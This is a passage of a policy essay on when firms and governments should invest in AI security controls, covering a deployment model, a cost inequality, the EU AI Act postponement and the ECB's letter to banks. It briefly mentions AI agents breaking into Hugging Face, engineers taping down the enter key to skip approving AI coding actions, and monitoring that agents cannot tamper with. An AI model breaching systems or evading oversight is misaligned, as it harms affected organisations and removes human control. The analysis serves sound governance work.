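Better AI raises the first term, but it also raises the amount subtracted. When λ is greater than 1, the amount subtracted grows faster than the first term until θ reaches λ. Choi illustrates this with healthcare, where breaches are expensive, by setting λ and μ to 2. As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00, and at a capability of 4 it recovers only to 1.34. In retail, where λ is 0.71, better AI always leads to more deployment. Choi scaled these values from average breach costs as illustrations, not estimates of what real firms do.

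The model also clarifies the objection that security spending may excuse faster development. Suppose the healthcare firm, with AI at capability 2, improves its containment until its λ is as low as the retailer's. Its best level of deployment rises from 1.00 to 2.62, and its profit rises from 0.50 to 3.42. Choi doesn't calculate what happens to expected breach losses, but his equations imply that they rise from 2.0 to about 3.1 because the firm uses so much more AI, even though each use is safer. In this example, λ would have to fall below about 0.29 for expected losses to fall below their original level.

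The firm is still much better off, but some of the damage from a breach falls on patients and other organisations. When Choi adds such harm to the healthcare example, at one and a half times the firm's own loss, the firm, left to itself, would still choose a deployment level of 1.00. The best level for society is zero if a regulator can limit deployment but can't control how much the firm spends on security.

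An AI company might respond to better security in much the same way, by training its next model sooner or giving its agents more freedom. The security can still be worthwhile, but a company that justifies security spending by the harm it will prevent should also say how much faster it expects to move as a result. If it can't, a regulator or customer could ask it to hold deployment steady until tests show the new controls work.

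## How governments weigh early action against waiting

Governments must decide when to require or fund security work. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why the timing is difficult. While a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

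The premise that the need for security controls will become clear only when it is too late to start is a version of Collingridge's dilemma. But acting early on security is easier to defend than some other early interventions. A government that pays hospitals to divide up their networks loses mostly money if the attacks never come, whereas banning a technology too soon deprives everyone of its benefits.

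Collingridge's remedy was trial and error, using designs that people could still change and whose mistakes would do little harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Neither gives a way to calculate when a precaution is worth its cost.

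### When building early pays

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for a control now. Let *C* be its cost, *p* the chance that the control will be needed before it could be ready if the government waits, and *D* the loss from being late.

A government that builds now pays *C* whatever happens. One that waits pays nothing unless the need arrives, but then it suffers the loss and still has to build the control, so its expected cost is *p*(*D* + *C*). Building now is cheaper if *C* < *p*(*D* + *C*), which rearranges to:

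D/C > (1 − p)/p

When *p* is 10%, the right-hand side is 9, so a control that costs €100 million is worth building now if being late would cost more than €900 million.

Sometimes the government can pay only a share *s* of the cost now, enough to keep the project on schedule, and pay the rest if the need appears. Its expected cost is *sC* + *p*(1 − *s*)*C*, and this is less than the cost of waiting if:

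D/C > s(1 − p)/p

If the government spends 20% of the €100 million full cost on preparation (*s* = 20%), the bar falls from 9 to 1.8 times the full cost. Spending that €20 million is worthwhile if being late would cost more than €180 million. The government has only a 10% chance of having to pay the other €80 million, so its average total bill is €28 million.

These results assume that a euro spent later counts as much as a euro spent now, that the control works, and that the early share really does keep the project on schedule. They also assume that the government will never need the control if it doesn't need it early. The bar moves when an assumption fails:

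| What changes | Bar for building everything now | Bar for paying 20% now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 1.8 |
| The control has only a 50% chance of working | 18 | 3.6 |
| The early share has only a 50% chance of keeping the schedule | 9 | 3.6 |
| The need would arrive in five years, and the government discounts the future by 5% a year | 11.8 | 2.4 |
| There is also a 40% chance that the need arrives later, when a government that waited would be ready | 5 | 1.0 |
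| *p* is 1% | 99 | 19.8 |
| *p* is 30% | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The estimate of *p* matters most. Two officials could agree on the cost of a control and the damage from being late, but still disagree about building it because one puts *p* at 1% and the other at 30%. The timing test helps estimate *p*, which is the chance that the capability arrives before the control, multiplied by the chance that somebody then uses it to attack.

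Preparation is good value only if the slow steps are cheap. For a secure data centre, the slow steps are getting the chips and constructing the building, which also make up most of the cost, so *s* might be closer to 80% than 20%. Writing a standard or drafting a law on staff vetting is also slow, but costs very little by comparison.

Other preparations also appear cheap. In the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, the three most cost-effective priorities were a public hub for AI security tools and guidance, specifications for testing by skilled attackers, and playbooks for responding to incidents. None of these requires a new chip or building. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. A government could write one cheaply, but carrying out its threats might be very expensive.

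The inequality also illustrates Nevo's point that companies underinvest in security when much of the harm falls on others. Suppose being late would cost a company five times the price of the control and cost everyone else another ten times. At *p* = 10%, acting early is worthwhile only if the loss from being late is more than nine times the control's price. The company's own loss is below that threshold, so it is better off waiting, even though the total loss of fifteen times the price justifies adding the control now.

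### What governments decided

One way to compare real decisions is to count how many times AI capability could double between the decision and the date it takes effect. The table uses doubling times of four months, which is near the fast end of recent estimates, and eight months, which is AISI's older estimate for cyber tasks.

| Measure | Decided | Takes effect | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 8 months |
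|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems | June 2024 | August 2026, now December 2027 | 6.5, now 10.5 | 3.3, now 5.3 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI inside products | June 2024 | August 2027, now August 2028 | 9.5, now 12.5 | 4.8, now 6.3 |
| EU powers to enforce duties on general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2026 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent | July 2026 | December 2026 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
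| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, amended in 2026 | January 2027 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Audits under Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 2028 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Action plans for the European Central Bank (ECB) | July 2026 | 31 October 2026 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No legal force | – | – |

Long-range projections depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Between the EU's vote in 2024 and December 2027, time horizons would grow about 38-fold at the slower rate and about 1,450-fold at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either rate will last that long.

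By December 2026, the EU's enforcement powers and its ban had taken effect. New York's law was a few weeks from starting. WXXI News had reported that developers would have to register from November (*NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026). The EU's high-risk duties were still a year or more away.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk based on their use. National Law Review gives employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed those duties to December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

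The legislators cited delays in the technical standards that explain how to comply and in setting up the national bodies that supervise companies and assess their systems. These delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. In a statement recorded in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council, which represents the member states, also cited legal certainty and competitiveness. The legislators did not argue that AI had become less dangerous.

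These reasons have merit. A company that has to comply before a standard exists may spend a lot of money on controls that turn out to be wrong. In the inequality, such controls have a low chance of working, which makes acting now harder to justify.

But the EU only partly compared the costs and benefits of postponement. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission estimated that the whole package would save roughly €297 million to €433 million, without estimating the harm that the postponed duties might have prevented. It did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no alternatives it could usefully compare.

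A hypothetical calculation shows how such an estimate could have helped. Suppose all the savings came from the postponement, and the duties would have had a 10% chance of preventing one serious incident during the delay. The postponement would then be worthwhile only if that incident would cost less than about €3.0 billion to €4.3 billion. That seems likely for a biased hiring tool but much less obvious for a failure of critical infrastructure.

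A government can pass a law early and still start the work the law requires too late. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, before most companies had built much around AI, so it did not act too late in Collingridge's sense. But the standards and national bodies required the longest sequence of steps, which could not be finished in 26 months.

The same regulation shows that the EU can also act quickly. The ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent took effect five months after adoption. The harm was already widespread, and the ban could take effect without a new technical standard because it requires developers to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in line with current practice.

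The postponement also has less to do with frontier AI security than the headlines suggest. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Omnibus left the duties on developers of general-purpose models in place. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For the most powerful models, they include adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, the part of the AI Act most closely related to protecting model weights. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows that the Act's general application date is unchanged, though some provisions have their own dates.

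### Why many doublings need not make a rule obsolete

Whether ten doublings make a rule obsolete depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a law requires extra security for any model that can complete a particular simulated attack. Within a few years, nearly every model may be able to complete it, including harmless ones that run on a phone, and the law would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

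New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A reporting duty like this stays useful as models become more capable, and probably becomes more useful.

The AI Act's duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity can also last, because what counts as adequate rises with attackers' abilities. But the term is vague, so someone has to keep updating what it means, and a company that dislikes the answer can dispute it. A rule requiring two independent layers of protection is easier to check but will probably become outdated sooner.

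Some rules depend on an unstated assumption about AI's capability. For example, requiring a person to approve every action by an AI agent works only while agents act slowly enough for people to keep up. At the ISACA Europe conference, according to ITPro, the security adviser Monica Verma described a company whose engineers got so tired of approving every change by their AI coding tools that they taped down the enter key. Olivier Schraner of Microsoft added that compulsory human approval cancels the speed that makes AI agents useful to defenders. Verma suggested instead using independent monitoring that agents can't tamper with, which could keep pace as they get faster.

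The best evidence that a general rule can last comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) of December 2022, which requires banks to manage the risks of their computer systems. In July 2026, after enough time for AI capability to double about five times at the slower rate, the ECB's chief supervisor wrote that DORA's requirements remained "highly relevant and valid".

### The European Central Bank's letter

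That supervisor was Claudia Buch, who wrote to the chief executives of the roughly 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with named responsibilities, resources and dates. She could set a deadline less than four months away because DORA already gave her the legal basis. The table counts only the months since the letter, so it leaves out the years it took to pass DORA and bring it into force.

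Buch's deadline was also for plans, not working controls. She separated short-term work, such as faster patching and better monitoring, from structural work, such as dividing networks and replacing equipment that its makers no longer support. She let the banks propose dates for both. A plan costs little compared with the work it describes, and to write one, a bank has to find out which steps will take longest. Requiring plans first is therefore a good example of paying a small share of the cost early.

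Buch moved an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case, so that the banks' limited security staff could concentrate on the new threat. She also wrote that the move to quantum-resistant encryption may take longer but "must start now", which is Mosca's argument about migration.

Other central banks chose a lighter approach on the same day. In *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, a Reuters report published by CNA, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts". He wanted banks and supervisors to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter treatment for lower-risk uses of AI.

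The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026), a Greek trade report, says the ECB planned no penalties for missing the deadline but could compare the banks' plans and intervene where it found gaps. Bailey's approach also has an advantage, because a bank may be more willing to admit a weakness to a supervisor that is not about to grade how well it is doing.

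The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that looks for threats to the whole financial system, supported the ECB with a formal warning. It expects frontier AI to favour attackers in the short to medium term. In its scenarios, an attack spreads through technology suppliers that many banks share, or a loss of trust causes a run on banks that seem less secure. If a bank acts too late in such cases, other banks and their customers bear most of the loss, which is a reason for a supervisor to set the timetable.

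The ECB's yearly review of 108 large banks found weaknesses in cybersecurity, supplier management or IT controls at 92% of them, according to *EZB*, a German-language report of 19 November 2026 (Bentzien). *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores.

The 92% figure suggests that most banks began their new action plans with old problems still to fix, even though Buch had told them to fix those problems without delay. It covers three broad areas, and a minor weakness may count as much as a serious one. It also doesn't show whether the action plans worked, because they were due only 19 days before the results came out. In an ISACA survey cited by ITPro, 71% of European security professionals said they had never held an exercise in responding to an AI-related incident. An exercise takes days to organise,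 so the time needed to build security controls can't explain the lack of practice.

### Dates, triggers and promises

The EU's timetable is an example of a rule with a fixed date. Companies can plan for the date and order equipment in time, but the date stays the same if the threat arrives sooner than expected. The deadline can also be postponed, as it was from August 2026 to December 2027. That delay rewarded firms that had bet on it over those that had spent money early to prepare. Some firms will make the same bet again, which makes the new deadline less effective.

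The Commission had first proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards or other support tools were available. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* puts the longest delay under that proposal at 16 months. The Council and Parliament instead fixed the delay for stand-alone systems at 16 months. This gave companies certainty, but it also meant the duties could no longer start sooner if the standards were finished early.

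A trigger based on readiness depends on the progress of the people who have to comply, not on how close the threat is. A trigger based on measured capability tracks the threat, but it has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose a control takes 24 months to build and becomes necessary when models reach a 16-hour time horizon. If horizons double every eight months, work has to start when the horizon is two hours. If they double every four months, work has to start at 15 minutes, and a law that set the trigger at two hours would leave the control a year late.

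Capability triggers work much better for a short final step. If companies have already done the slow preparation and need only six months to finish, the right trigger is 9.5 hours at the slower rate and 5.7 hours at the faster one. A cautious legislator could choose 5.7 hours, and at worst the control would be ready six months early. So it makes sense to set fixed dates for the slow preparation and use a capability trigger for switching the control on.

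Somebody also has to measure the capability. Independent tests can be too easy for the newest models, as AISI's were, and a developer that tests its own model has a reason to report a low score. The AI Act relies on a cruder measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Regulators can check computing power more easily than capability, but the threshold becomes a worse guide as developers get more capability from the same computing power.

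Voluntary promises can take effect immediately. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

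Companies can easily update a voluntary promise when the threat changes, but they can also easily drop it when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause development. The auditor could be the most valuable part of the accord. If auditors publish their findings, customers and legislators will learn whether companies have kept their promises, and a later law could build on the audits. Otherwise, outsiders will have to trust the companies, much as they do now.

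### The case against haste

Compliance takes money and skilled workers' time. A small company that has to document its AI system may have only one engineer who understands it, and the paperwork takes that engineer away from improving security. Regulators can reduce this burden by dropping less urgent demands, as Buch did with the questionnaire, or by exempting low-risk uses, as Bowman suggests. The burden is therefore a stronger argument against badly designed rules than against early ones.

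A rule can also delay useful products, and *C* should include the value of what people lose. If a control costs €100 million and delays benefits worth €400 million, *C* is €500 million. At *p* = 10%, being late would then have to cost more than €4.5 billion, rather than €900 million, for acting now to be worthwhile. This objection is serious for rules that keep a product off the market, but it has little force against a rule that makes a bank replace an unsupported router.

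Early rules may target the wrong threat. The EU finished the AI Act two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a detailed rulebook from 2024 would probably not have covered hundreds of agents working together. Legislators can reduce this risk by stating the result they want and leaving the method to standards that experts revise regularly. Buch described the change in cyber threats as a long-term shift, not tied to "any single tool", so her instructions shouldn't become obsolete when the next model appears. But generally worded laws still need standards, and late standards forced the EU to postpone.

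The main objection to early action in Washington is that rivals will keep developing AI. In *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), the Associated Press reports Trump's promise not to hold the technology back. A few days earlier, he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The ESRB has a similar worry about Europe, where dependence on foreign AI companies is already a strategic risk. That dependence would grow if strict rules drove developers out.

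One reply is that a lead in AI is worth little if rivals can steal the models. Another is that much security work doesn't slow AI development at all. Trump signed the accord on the same day he promised never to stifle AI, so he evidently objects to slowing down and not to every control. But a government that has ruled out slowing AI can't give itself more time when a control is late, so it has more reason than others to start early on security work that takes a long time.
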